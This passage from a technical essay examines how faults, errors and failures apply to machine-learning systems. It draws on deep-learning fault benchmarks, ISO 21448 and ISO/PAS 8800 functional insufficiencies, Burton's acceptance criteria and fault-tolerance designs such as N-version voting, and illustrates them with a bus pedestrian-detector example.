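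Most such mismatches probably arose because the builders had to supply missing code and data themselves. Of the 305 faults, 84% came from Stack Overflow, where people rarely post their full code and data. The original developers' problems were still real, but the evidence that automatic tools can find such faults is weaker, because much of it comes from tests on altered copies.

Jahangirova and colleagues also ran each faulty and repaired version 20 times. They dropped the two conditions on data for 44 faults involving tensor shapes, where the content of the data hardly matters. This left 90 faults to try. They reproduced 49, of which 46 behaved the same way in every run.

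The results for Defects4ML bear on the claim that people can find and fix the cause. Of its 29 realistic faults, 12 were reproducible and six could not be reproduced for technical reasons. In the other 11 cases the programs ran, but the repair did not reliably help. Nine showed no statistically significant difference, and in two the repaired version did worse. Someone had proposed each of these repairs to solve a real problem. Two training runs of the same program can produce different models, so people who see a better result after a change and conclude that they have found the fault may be seeing chance variation.

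The same figures weaken AIODC's case study. Of the 100 entries in Defects4ML, 71 were either unsuitable for the realism study (32) or failed at least one condition (39). Only 58 entries lie outside Alannsary's sample of 42, so at least 13 of his defects must be among the 71.

Because real faults are in short supply, researchers can make mutants, which are programs or models with a small deliberate fault. They make some mutants by changing the data or the training code before training, and others by changing the numbers inside a finished model. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, asked which kind behaves more like a real fault.

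They took real faults from four public datasets, made mutants from the repaired programs, and trained each version several times. For every test input they recorded how often the repaired model was right while the mutant was wrong, and did the same for the model with the real fault. They then calculated two measures of overlap. Simplified to yes-or-no detection, with *M* as the set of inputs that expose the mutant and *F* as the set that exposes the real fault, the measures are:

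- coupling strength = |*M* ∩ *F*| / |*M*|
- behavioural similarity = |*M* ∩ *F*| / |*M* ∪ *F*|

Suppose 10 images expose a mutant of the pedestrian detector, 40 expose the real fault, and 8 of these expose both. The coupling strength is 8/10 = 0.8, so a test that catches the mutant will probably catch the real fault too. The behavioural similarity is only 8/42, or about 0.19, because the real fault also affects 32 images that the mutant handles correctly.

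Mutants made before training scored significantly higher on both measures. This fits an earlier comparison by Humbatova and colleagues, who found nothing in their taxonomy that resembled a change to a finished model. However, the more realistic mutants take longer to produce because each needs its own training run. Ahmed and colleagues cite one comparison in which a tool that alters finished models produced mutants about 61 times faster. They also drew on three of the benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues criticise, but kept only faults they could reproduce and adapted the code where necessary.

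A tool can cover every kind of fault on a list and still fail to reproduce most of the faults that developers report. Yu and colleagues count all ten kinds of fault in the model layer as covered by some tool. But the realism study by Jahangirova and colleagues found that DeepCrime, a leading tool that makes its changes before training, could fully reproduce only 62 of the 305 benchmark faults (20%). The share rises to 43% without two benchmarks that DeepCrime is badly suited to. One reason for the low share is that 38% of the faults combine several mistakes, while DeepCrime inserts one at a time.

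### Wrong answers without a defect

In the garage's program, a single price of −42 euros was enough to prove that the code was wrong. A single misclassification by a learned model is much weaker evidence of a defect. Engineers can label every image correctly, choose a sensible loss function and collect plenty of data, and the detector will still miss some people. There may therefore be no defect to find when the detector misses one person.

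Researchers who study fault localisation, the search for the part of a program or its data that causes bad behaviour, accept this. Jahangirova and colleagues use a definition in which a deep learning system has a fault only if its behaviour is inadequate for the task and the root cause is a human mistake in development or training. One wrong answer is not enough to show that either condition is met.

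Defenders of the classic terms can reply that engineers should look for faults by comparing models, as the two realism studies already do. Ahmed and colleagues count a test input as exposing a fault only if the repaired model gets it right and the faulty one gets it wrong. Jahangirova and colleagues require the worst of 20 repaired models to perform at least as well as the best of 20 faulty ones. On this approach, a misclassification is a reason to investigate, and engineers have evidence of a fault when removing it makes a reliable difference.

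Suppose the bus company trains its detector 20 times with the wrong umbrella labels, and each model misses about 50 of 1,000 people at night. The engineers correct the labels and train another 20 models, each of which misses about 30. The wrong labels were a fault in the classic sense, and they account for roughly 20 of the 50 misses. The engineers may not be able to say which 20 misses, because retraining can also change the answers for people without umbrellas.

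The reply works for those 20 misses but is harder to apply to the other 30. A defender could say that they have a cause nobody has found yet, which may be true. "Not enough training data" is already on the list, and more data would probably prevent a few of them. But people can say that almost any model had too little data, so this does little to explain why this model missed a particular person. Some of the 30 people may have been so poorly lit that the image contains no trace of them, in which case no change to the labels or the training would help.

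Defenders of this view must therefore choose between a narrow and a broad meaning of "fault". If a fault must be a human mistake that developers can correct, some failures have no fault behind them, and the classic chain from fault to error to failure does not hold for them. If a fault can be any hypothesised cause, the chain holds, but the "fault" behind the 30 misses may be the decision to use a camera at all. The view works best when there are more misses than there should be and a correction removes the excess. It is of little help in explaining the misses that remain after everyone has done their job well.

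### The detector's four changes on the longer list

The longer list has an entry for three of the four changes to the detector.

| Change | Likely fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens | Low data quality in operation | Clean the lens; train on images from dirty lenses |
| More night buses | Input drift, or too few night images in the training data | Collect night images and retrain |
| Scooter riders count as people | Concept drift, or an outdated model | Relabel the riders and retrain |
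| Retrained model | None, unless somebody finds a mistake in the retraining | None required |

The dirty lens is the easiest case, but the schemes still classify it differently. Yu and colleagues count poor data in operation as a fault. AIODC's Data value covers only training and test data, so a rater would probably have to choose Not Related. Jahangirova and colleagues' definition requires a human mistake in development or training, so it excludes the dirt but would include a decision to train only on images from clean lenses.

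For the night buses, "input drift" is a poor name for a fault. It describes what happened on the roads, and the engineers can't repair a timetable that the company wants to keep. The lack of night images is a better candidate because the engineers can correct it.

The scooter riders show why a list of faults needs dates. An annotator who left the riders unmarked in January followed the instructions of the time. Once the company takes on its new duty in March, the same labels are wrong. As the view requires, an engineer can find and fix the problem, by correcting the labels and retraining the model, but nobody made a mistake when they created the labels. "Wrong labels" and "outdated model" are useful descriptions only if somebody records which requirement was in force and when.

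The retrained model is the hardest case to fit into a longer list of faults. Retraining is meant to fix an outdated model, but here it caused at least 450 new misses per 100,000 people while keeping the detector within its limit. If the engineers discover that they accidentally dropped a batch of daytime images, they have an ordinary training-data fault. Unless they find something like that, the longer list gives them no more reason than the short one to say that anything is wrong.

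## The view that the cause is an insufficient model and failure is a broken statistical requirement

After the bus company corrected the umbrella labels, its system still missed about 30 of every 1,000 people at night. Safety engineers in the car industry call the cause of such misses a functional insufficiency, which is a limit in what a system can do that produces wrong outputs although nothing in the system is broken. Many of them also expect every model to be wrong sometimes, so they judge a system by how often it goes wrong. An engineer can accept this idea of the cause and still reject the idea that failure depends on how often the system is wrong.

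### How the term entered the standards

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions. Engineers who follow it assume that the intended function is safe, and they look for hardware and software faults that could make the vehicle depart from that function. This approach misses the danger from a camera that works exactly as designed but can't make out a person in the dark.

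ISO (2022) covers such cases in a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The standard defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to dangerous behaviour. For example, a cruise control's specification might not fully define the distance to the vehicle in front, so the car follows too closely. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range.

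An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle.

Harm may also require several insufficiencies at once. ISO describes a car that steers itself on motorways while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For an accident to happen, one condition must make the car steer wrongly, the driver must be inattentive, and a second condition must stop the camera from detecting the inattention.

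An insufficiency is a fault under the 2004 definition, which covers any judged or supposed cause of an error. The new term therefore doesn't change the classic chain from fault to error to failure. ISO concedes that "one could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults", but keeps the terms separate because engineers need different measures against each. The separate term is useful as a warning to engineers that they may search for a mistake and find none.

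A dormant fault doesn't have to be dangerous, but ISO counts a limitation as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to dangerous behaviour or stop the system from dealing with misuse. If the detector can't recognise people on rooftops, that is a limitation but not a functional insufficiency, because those people aren't in a bus's path.

### Burton's chain

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) combines ISO's terms with the chain of Avižienis and colleagues. Burton considers a model trained before release, followed by post-processing software that prevents, detects or compensates for the model's errors. His chain has six links, and the last column of the table adds the nearest classic term for each.

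| Link | In the pedestrian detector | Classic term |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The training set has few images of dark streets | Cause of the fault |
| Insufficiency | The model is poor at recognising people in dark clothes | Dormant fault |
| Triggering condition | A man in a dark coat stands at an unlit crossing | Activation pattern |
| Wrong model output | The list omits the man | Error in the system (and failure of the model) |
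| Inadequate compensation | A comparison with earlier images does not restore him | Fault tolerance that does not stop the error |
| Unsafe action | The driver gets no warning | Failure of the system, if the requirement covers it |

Burton's fifth link is a safety-related failure. It occurs when post-processing compensates so poorly for a wrong output that an unsafe action can follow, whether or not anyone is hurt. He defers to the older standards on faults in the computer that runs the model.

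The causes he names include limits in the training data or the model's architecture, too little knowledge of the inputs the system will meet, and the difficulty of checking enough answers when checking is expensive. He also names distributional shift, a change in the inputs between training and use, but it fits the chain badly. More night buses make the triggering conditions more common but can't cause a new insufficiency in an unchanged model, so an engineer who looks for one will waste her time.

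A triggering condition also determines the outcome less strictly than the activation pattern in the garage example. Every stay that crosses midnight gets a wrong price, whereas a dark coat only makes a miss more likely. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 people at night wear dark coats, and the detector misses 32 of them (12.8%) and 18 of the other 750 (2.4%). The miss rate is more than five times as high for people in dark coats, but the detector still finds 218 of those 250.

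Comparisons like this make "insufficiency" a testable explanation. A new test could refute the claim that the model misses people in dark coats five times as often as others, whereas saying that it missed the man because it generalises poorly only restates the miss.

### The contract and the acceptance criterion

Engineers cannot write a complete specification, so Burton wants them to state what the system must guarantee whenever certain assumptions hold. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. It needs to specify who counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system must detect them, and how many wrong answers in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

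Burton writes such a contract as a logical condition:

for every input *i* in *I*, *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

- *I* is the set of all possible inputs, and *i* is one of them.
- *A*(*i*) is true if the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating domain and the rest of the vehicle.
- *M*(*i*) is the output of the whole machine learning system, including post-processing, for that input.
- *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is true if this output satisfies the guarantees.
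- The arrow ⇒ means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". An input that breaks the assumptions can't break the contract.

For the detector, let one input be one encounter with a person, including all the camera's images of them. *A* is true if the encounter happens on one of the company's routes, by day or by night, and *G* is true if the driver gets a warning. A single missed person makes the contract false, so the detector broke it soon after release. Testing could not prove the contract true even for a much better detector, because nobody can try every input.

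Burton therefore replaces "every input" with a probability:

(sum of *p*(*i*) over inputs where *A* and *G* are both true) ÷ (sum of *p*(*i*) over inputs where *A* is true) ≥ *AC*

Here *p*(*i*) is the probability that input *i* occurs in the operating domain, and these probabilities add up to 1. The fraction is the probability that the system meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. *AC* is the acceptance criterion, the lowest such probability that people are prepared to accept.

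ISO uses "acceptance criterion" more broadly, for any criterion that represents the absence of unreasonable risk. The criterion can be an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics, or a comparison, such as requiring that an unwanted steering correction disturb the car no more than a gust of side wind.

The company allows the detector to miss 2% of people, so *AC* is 0.98. At release, the probability of a warning is 0.986, so the detector is acceptable.

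### An even test set gives the wrong answer

Nobody knows *p*(*i*) for real streets. Burton's practical substitute is a measured failure rate, λ:

λ = (number of tested inputs where *A* is true and *G* is false) ÷ (number of tested inputs where *A* is true)

The system passes if 1 − λ > *AC*. Each tested input now counts equally, but some inputs are more common on the road than others, so Burton advises testers to choose inputs that reflect the distribution they expect in operation.

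Suppose the company's testers ignore this advice and collect 1,000 encounters by day and 1,000 by night. The detector misses 10 people by day and 50 by night, so λ is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%. Since 1 − λ is 0.97, below the required 0.98, the detector fails the test, although its true miss rate in service is 1.4%. Testing only by day would be much worse, because the measured rate would be 1% and even a detector that found nobody after dark would pass.

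The testers can correct the overall rate by weighting each group by its share in service, which brings it back to 1.4%. The even split then becomes an advantage, because it measures the night rate more precisely. If they had tested 2,000 people in the proportions found on the road, only 200 would have been night encounters, with about 10 misses. Chance alone could easily make that 5 or 15, which would put the night rate anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%. But the testers have to estimate the weights, and Burton accepts that any measured rate will only approximate the real one because the distribution is never fully known.

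He also points out that a lower target rate requires a more exact estimate. If the limit were one miss in 100,000 people, the company would need about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting it. Few companies can run such a test after every update.

### A broken criterion with every assumption intact

When the company extends its night service and the share of people encountered by day falls to 60%, the probability of a warning drops to 0.974, below the criterion of 0.98. Yet every encounter still satisfies *A*, because night encounters were always part of the operating domain.

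The contract's *A* applies to one input at a time, so it can't express a condition on the mix of inputs, such as "90% of people appear by day". That assumption is part of *p*(*i*), which is outside the contract. A program that checks *A* for each image would raise no alarm on any night bus. To notice the change, the company has to count its encounters by day and by night, or set a separate criterion for each. Burton's list of possible guarantees includes one of this kind, an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

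The statistical view handles this case better than the classic chain, under which engineers struggled to find an error that corresponded to the rise in the miss rate. They can now say that the system no longer meets its requirement without finding such an error or claiming that any part of the system has changed. However, they may be slow to notice the failure, because at the new rate they should expect 26 misses in 1,000 encounters where the limit allows 20, and a difference of six can easily be due to chance.

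The choice of *A* matters even more for the dirty lens. If the company writes "the lens is clean" into the assumptions, encounters with a dirty lens drop out of both sums. The detector can then miss 3.5% of people and still satisfy the contract. If the assumptions allow for dirt, the probability of a warning is 0.965 and the detector fails. Burton says that engineers must also argue that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, but he doesn't develop this argument. Without it, a company could meet almost any criterion by excluding the hard cases. ISO treats a similar problem more strictly. It gives a sensor blocked by ice as an example of something that can lead to dangerous behaviour and requires a response from the driver or the automation.

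Including scooter riders changes *G* instead. Once the guarantee covers them, the detector no longer meets the criterion. "Insufficiency of specification" describes this better than "wrong labels" because it places the problem in the requirement and doesn't imply that an annotator made a mistake. ISO allows for such an insufficiency to exist before anyone knows about it. It also defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", so a company can't defend a dangerous omission just by pointing to its own specification.

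The retrained model meets the criterion, so on the statistical view it has not failed. But ISO notes that the behaviour a developer intends might not match what the driver expects, and that overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse. For example, a driver may have stopped watching the pavement on bright days because the old model performed so well in those conditions, and the 98% figure does not measure that danger.

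### When one wrong output is a failure

Burton uses "failure" in three ways. In his causal chain, it is a poorly compensated output that can lead to an unsafe action. In the formula for λ, every input that breaks *G* adds to the "failure rate". In his pedestrian example below, the system fails when it does not meet the acceptance criterion.

In all three uses, a wrong model output is an error in the system, and it is a failure only if it breaks the written requirement. Suppose the man at the crossing appears in 15 images. The table compares a case where the model misses him in three images and post-processing fills the gaps with a case where it misses him in all 15.

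| Requirement as written | Omitted from 3 images; the driver gets a warning | Omitted from all 15; the driver gets no warning |
|---|---|---|
| The list must be right in every image | Failure | Failure |
| The detector must warn about every person | Error | Failure |
| The detector must warn about at least 98% of people | Error | Error, unless the share falls below 98% |

This view is the hardest to accept because, even if a detector gives no warning when a man steps in front of a bus, the company can say that the detector did not fail. If the requirement is only a percentage, the missing warning is not a service failure, and only a dependability failure is possible.

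The choice of word matters because a company is likely to investigate failures but only count errors that fall within an allowance. The choice also gives developers the excuse that Cooper and colleagues worried about. A percentage can also hide harm that is concentrated in one group. A group that makes up 2% of the people on the road could get no warnings, and the detector would still meet a 98% criterion if it found everybody else.

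Burton's formulas suggest a solution. The company can keep the contract, under which each missed person is a failure that somebody should investigate, and use the criterion only to limit how often the detector may break the contract. This preserves nearly all of the statistical view, because the company still decides whether to release the detector based on its failure rate.

### Burton's pedestrian analysis

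Burton illustrates his framework with pedestrian recognition for automated driving. He requires the system to correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of *N* images, with a detection rate and positional precision sufficient to avoid a collision. Missing a pedestrian in a single image need not violate this requirement. He leaves engineers to set the range, *N*, the rate and the permitted deviation.

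He then works through the ways the model could go wrong, in an excerpt from a longer analysis:

| Wrong output | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in design | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Poor generalisation | Underspecification; too little oversight | Balanced training set | Not applicable |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence values | Overconfidence from uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling | Not applicable |
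| Missed person | Poor robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |
| Missed person | Poor generalisation | Underspecification; too little oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with sensor data |
| False alarm | Reliance on misleading cues | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set | Checks on the output |
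| False alarm | Poor generalisation | Distributional shift | Not applicable | Out-of-distribution detection |

Temperature scaling adjusts a model's confidence scores so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions given a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Adversarial training uses inputs deliberately altered to mislead the model. A robustness certificate is a proof that changes to an input below a certain size won't alter the model's answer. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that look unlike the training data.

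Burton thinks misses may be harder to catch in operation than false alarms, and possibly more dangerous. He therefore suggests developers may want a model that misses fewer people even if it raises more false alarms, provided the false alarms are scattered enough for post-processing to filter them out.

Out-of-distribution detection, in the last row, would not have helped the bus company, whose problem was an increase in night images. The method checks each image separately, and a night image is not out of distribution for a model trained on night images.

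Burton pairs most of the measures with a metric but gives no values for the metrics. He did not train a model, run a test, or compare a system built with his framework to one built without it. His analysis shows that engineers can fill in the chain for a realistic task, but it does not establish whether doing so makes a detector safer. He leaves applications to particular domains for future work, and asks researchers who propose safety methods to show that their methods reduce the overall rate of safety-related failures.

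### Four kinds of evidence

Because testing can't establish a very low failure rate by itself, Burton wants developers to combine four kinds of evidence:

- *Direct measurement*: the failure rate of the whole system on representative tests.
- *Evaluation of insufficiencies*: how the model's errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them, how well it withstands small changes to its inputs, and what an inspection of its inner workings reveals.
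- *Measures in operation*: the share of dangerous errors that checks catch while the system runs, which engineers call diagnostic coverage.
- *Measures in design*: better training data, a different type of model, or a narrower operating domain.

He expresses the first three as a condition, which in slightly shortened form is:

(for every property *k*, *E*ₖ ≥ *VT*ₖ and *OT*ₖ ≥ *DC*ₖ) ⇒ᵢₙ𝒹 1 − λ ≥ *AC*

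*E*ₖ is the measured value of property *k*, such as robustness to rain, and *VT*ₖ is its validation target, the value it has to reach. *OT*ₖ is the share of errors of kind *k* that the checks catch in operation, and *DC*ₖ is the share they need to catch. The arrow with the subscript "ind" marks an inductive step, in which the evidence supports the conclusion without proving it. Burton calls the gap between the evidence and the conclusion a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

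The detector example shows why the contract applies to the whole system and not only to the model. Suppose the company adds a radar that detects 40% of the people the model misses at night, which lowers the system's night miss rate from 5% to 3%. With 60% of encounters by day, the overall miss rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. The system is back within the limit, though the model is no better.

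If the evidence isn't convincing, developers change the design and collect new evidence. Burton expects that for many applications they will never have a sufficient argument unless they reduce the system's requirements. The bus company could do that by switching the detector off at night and telling its drivers.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and later applications

Burton hoped that the standards then in preparation would adopt a causal model of this kind. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), contains one. Engineers are to adapt ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system, and extend ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies. They use the causal model to understand where insufficiencies come from and to derive safety requirements and countermeasures.

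*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the central clause: a triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, resulting in an AI error", which can then propagate through the AI system. Faults and insufficiencies are thus alternative causes at the same point in the chain, and everything after them follows the classic order. The main change from the 2004 scheme is that "fault" no longer covers every cause of an error.

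The document doesn't specify what *AC* should be. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for such varied uses of AI, and asks each project to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that the system is safe enough. Hazard analysis is also outside the document's scope. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) similarly states that engineers must formulate the system-level requirements before they begin the AI safety process. Somebody must supply the first version of the AI requirements, but engineers can revise it later, since *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists insufficiencies found during operation among the recommended sources for these requirements.

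Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a project might derive a statistical requirement for a component that detects stop signs. A safety analysis of the vehicle first sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the expected number of signs over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. Since the camera photographs each sign many times, engineers can then work out how many of those images the component has to get right. The resulting requirement is for the component to correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the images where one is within 80 metres.

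Under this requirement, one missed image is an error and not a failure. But the same 95% score can have very different consequences for road safety. Suppose a car passes 20 stop signs and photographs each one 20 times, which makes 400 images, of which the component may miss 20. If it misses one image of each sign, it still detects each sign in 19 images, and the car will stop every time. If it misses all 20 images of a single sign, the car may drive straight through a junction. The requirement therefore needs a second one alongside it, such as the limit on successive errors that Burton suggests, because the detection rate for images does not guarantee the detection rate for signs, which is the one that matters.

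Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work at NVIDIA, provide some measurements on a different question, whether engineers can find the condition that triggered a particular error. They took 1,996 clips of real driving, disturbed the images in seven ways, including fog, rain, darkness and motion blur, and examined how a driving model's planned path changed. Because they had added the disturbances themselves, they knew the triggering condition in each case.

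A simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances. A statistical method for drawing a graph of causes and effects consistently linked only three of them (brightness, darkness and random noise) to a change in the planned path. The graph never included fog, rain, motion blur or a blocked sensor, perhaps because their effects were weak. A program trained to name the disturbance from the signals further down the chain was right about 30% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 30.8% of the time.

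These results come from one driving model and artificial disturbances, so they are weak evidence of how often engineers would succeed elsewhere. They do suggest that some links in the chain are easier to establish than others. Engineers can show that fog makes errors more frequent by comparing many clips with and without it, but it is much harder to show that fog caused a particular error, even when they added the fog themselves.

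## The view that every learned model is faulty and the system must tolerate it

A system can stop an error without anyone knowing what caused it. In the garage, a check that rejects negative prices would have kept the −42 euros off the display whether the cause was a bad line of code, a wrong clock or a defective chip. Some researchers want developers of learned systems to rely on this kind of protection, because they expect a model to be wrong sometimes however carefully it was built.

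Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021), in *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems*, call machine learning systems "inherently faulty not by design, but by paradigm". They keep the chain of fault, error and failure from the 2004 paper. They argue that faults in traditional software come mainly from design mistakes, so better design prevents them. A learned model is a statistical approximation, so it is sometimes wrong even if nobody made a mistake. Preventing faults in a model essentially means making it more accurate, and because this works only up to a point, designers also need fault tolerance.

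The claim that every learned model is faulty goes too far. Somebody could check the move of a model trained to play noughts and crosses in each of the few thousand possible positions, and if every move were right, it would be odd to call the model faulty. The claim is more convincing for a task like recognising people in the street, where nobody can check every input and some images don't contain enough information for a right answer. Safety engineers would call many of the resulting weaknesses functional insufficiencies. Myllyaho and colleagues call them faults, which lets them borrow remedies from traditional fault tolerance.

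### How learned systems misbehave

Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who described three kinds of misbehaviour. The first is an unexpected input-output pair, in which the model gives a wrong output, as when the bus company's detector misses a man in a dark coat. The second is poor-quality input, which is broken or incomplete, for example because several fields are empty. The third is decay, which one practitioner summed up by saying that "prediction models predict the past".

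The study also separates individual errors, which happen occasionally or with certain inputs, from systematic errors, which affect many inputs or a whole part of the task. A detector that misses half of all scooter riders makes a systematic error. Myllyaho and colleagues say that one extreme individual error can do more harm than a systematic error that users never notice. One practitioner's system could register a user who liked both sports and fashion as both a man and a woman, and this caused no significant problems.

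The practitioners named three causes:

- *A poor or buggy model.* The model itself produces wrong results.
- *Faulty integration.* The model's results are right, but the software around it spoils them. On one platform, an off-by-one mistake gave every user the predictions meant for the previous user.
- *Misuse of results.* The model does what its developers built it to do, but people use its results for something else.

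Like the garage's midnight fault, the off-by-one mistake is a design mistake, and ordinary care could have prevented it. The claim that learned systems are faulty "by paradigm" therefore explains only some of the misbehaviour in the study.

The account of decay is also ambiguous. The practitioners described input drift, a change in the inputs, but Myllyaho and colleagues later treat decay as another name for concept drift. The two call for different designs because a program can measure a change in the inputs, but nobody can tell from the inputs alone that the right answers have changed.

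### Five interviews in October 2020

The evidence comes from five semi-structured interviews of about two hours each, held remotely in October 2020. All the interviewees worked for Finnish companies with international operations and had 5 to 20 years of industrial experience in machine learning. Their projects included work for banks, media houses and telecommunications firms. The researchers found the interviewees through existing contacts between universities and industry.

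Each interview began with open questions about problems the interviewee had seen. The researchers then showed slides of designs taken from machine learning research and from traditional fault tolerance. For each design, they asked whether it made sense and whether the interviewee had used it or could use it. They stopped after five interviews because the last ones added nothing significant.

The interviewees gave their own views rather than just agreeing with the slides. They saw little use in running copies of the same model as backups for one another, because this protects against problems in the computing environment but not in the model. All five brought up monitoring the distribution of inputs, which was not on the researchers' list. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of what experienced people find useful, but it doesn't show how much the designs help, because nobody counted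 failures with and without them. The five interviewees already had links to the researchers and may share the same habits, and the interviews took place two years before the release of ChatGPT.

The interviewees said fault tolerance often got little attention. Customers seldom knew enough to ask for it, and some were intimidated if a developer raised it too early in a project.

### What each design stops and what gets past it

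| Design | How it interrupts the chain | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on inputs | Keep out inputs likely to activate a fault | Drift within the limits; normal-looking inputs that the model gets wrong |
| Limits on outputs | Stop impossible or forbidden outputs | Plausible wrong outputs; drift within the limits |
| Monitoring the distribution of inputs | Warns people that the model may start to decay | Single errors; concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged |
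| Monitoring the distribution of outputs | Warns people that the answers as a whole have shifted | Single errors; changes that cancel each other out |
| Switching between models | Sends each input to the model that handles its kind best | Inputs that nobody planned for |
| Multi-armed bandit | Sends fewer inputs to models that do badly | Single errors; anything that the measure of success leaves out |
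| Voting | Lets the majority overrule a model's error | Errors that most of the models share |
| Default output | Replaces a detected error with a simple, predictable answer | Errors that nobody detects |

Hard limits are easy to add, and they work well when somebody knows which values can't be right. The interviewees' examples included a negative age and two passengers in the same seat. A bank can also replace a very high income with a maximum that its model handles well. But no limit can rule out the pedestrian detector's most dangerous output, an empty list, because that is also the right output for an empty street. Limits that rest on a wrong assumption also block valid inputs, and with too many limits, the system may give only the results its builders expected.

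Distribution monitors use data from many cases together. When the bus company extends its night service, the share of people its buses meet at night rises from 10% to 40%. In every 1,000 encounters, about 400 now happen at night instead of the expected 100, a difference too large to mistake for chance. The expected number of misses rises only from 14 to 26, and to count them the company would first have to find the people its detector missed. A monitor can therefore give an early warning without anyone knowing the right answers. However, it can't protect the man at the crossing, and it would raise the same alarm if the company cut its night service, which would lower the miss rate.

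One interviewee described a check that does use correct answers. Their platform had registered and unregistered users, and the developers already knew some facts about the registered ones. They could occasionally have the model predict those facts and compare its predictions with what they knew. The bus company could do something similar by having people label a random sample of images every week. Unlike monitoring the inputs, labelling a sample can reveal concept drift, provided the labels follow the current requirement.

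A multi-armed bandit divides the inputs among several models and gradually sends more of them to whichever does best. A shopping site, for example, can count a click on a recommended product as a success. A model that now gets 1% of the inputs may be the best one in a few weeks if customers' tastes change, so it can be worth keeping. Two interviewees preferred bandits to other ways of using several models. But a bandit only reduces the number of people who receive wrong answers and doesn't detect the answers themselves. It also suits the bus company badly, because the system gets no signal like a click when it misses a pedestrian, and the company would have to put weaker models on the road to find out which ones they were.

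An input switch chooses the model in advance by a rule, such as one model for each image format. This avoids the wait while a bandit learns, but somebody has to know beforehand which model is better for which inputs.

A default output is usually the last resort. If a media site's recommendation model produces nothing usable, the site can show its most popular items so that the front page isn't empty. On the bus, the equivalent is a light that shows the driver that the detector is off. The system can also pass the input to a second model. In either case, something has to detect the error first, which is the hard part when a wrong answer looks like a correct one.

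### When several models share their errors

Voting needs no separate check to recognise a wrong answer, but it depends on the models making different mistakes. If two pedestrian detectors each miss 5% of people at night and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Machida (2025) gives a formula for the more realistic case in which they are not:

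reliability = 1 − *α* × *P*(*E*ₐ)

*P*(*E*ₐ) is the probability that the first model makes an error, and *α* is the probability that the second is also wrong when the first is. If *α* is 0.6, the two detectors together would miss 3% of people at night, twelve times the rate if their errors were independent.

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by independent teams often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also cites later work by Hatton, who showed that several versions can bring useful gains without being independent, so the practical question is how much of the gain remains when versions share failures.

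Adding more models helps less than it seems. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of models that answer a question correctly:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of models, *p* is the chance that each is right, and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, and a majority vote becomes more reliable as long as *p* is above one half. If *ρ* is 0.3, five models reduce the variance only as much as about 2.3 independent models would, and no number of models can reduce it more than about 3.3 independent ones would.

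Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran five object-detection models on the same 2,000 images from a driving simulator and calculated how often at least one model was right about an object. This share, which they call coverage, is the most that any voting rule could achieve, since no rule can correct an error that all the models make. Coverage rose from 0.806 with one model to 0.956 with all five.

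The votes themselves gained much less. Nagao and Machida scored them by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. The best vote used four models, accepted an object if at least half of them reported it, and scored 0.609. The best single model scored 0.588. Adding the fifth and weakest model lowered the vote's score to 0.559, below that of the best single model. When all five had to agree, the score was 0.410.

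The choice of models mattered more than their number. Adding a second model from the same family as the first raised coverage only from 0.81 to about 0.84, while adding one with a different structure raised it to 0.92. The voting rule also affects which failures remain. A bus that warns its driver when any model reports a person will miss fewer people but give more false alarms than one that waits for all the models to agree. With more than two possible answers, there may be no majority. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) describes three models naming three different signs, and reports fewer severe misclassifications when the vote accounts for each model's confidence.

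Models for the same task can also differ greatly in quality. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5% for 15 language models on multiple-choice questions. A simple majority vote would give the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

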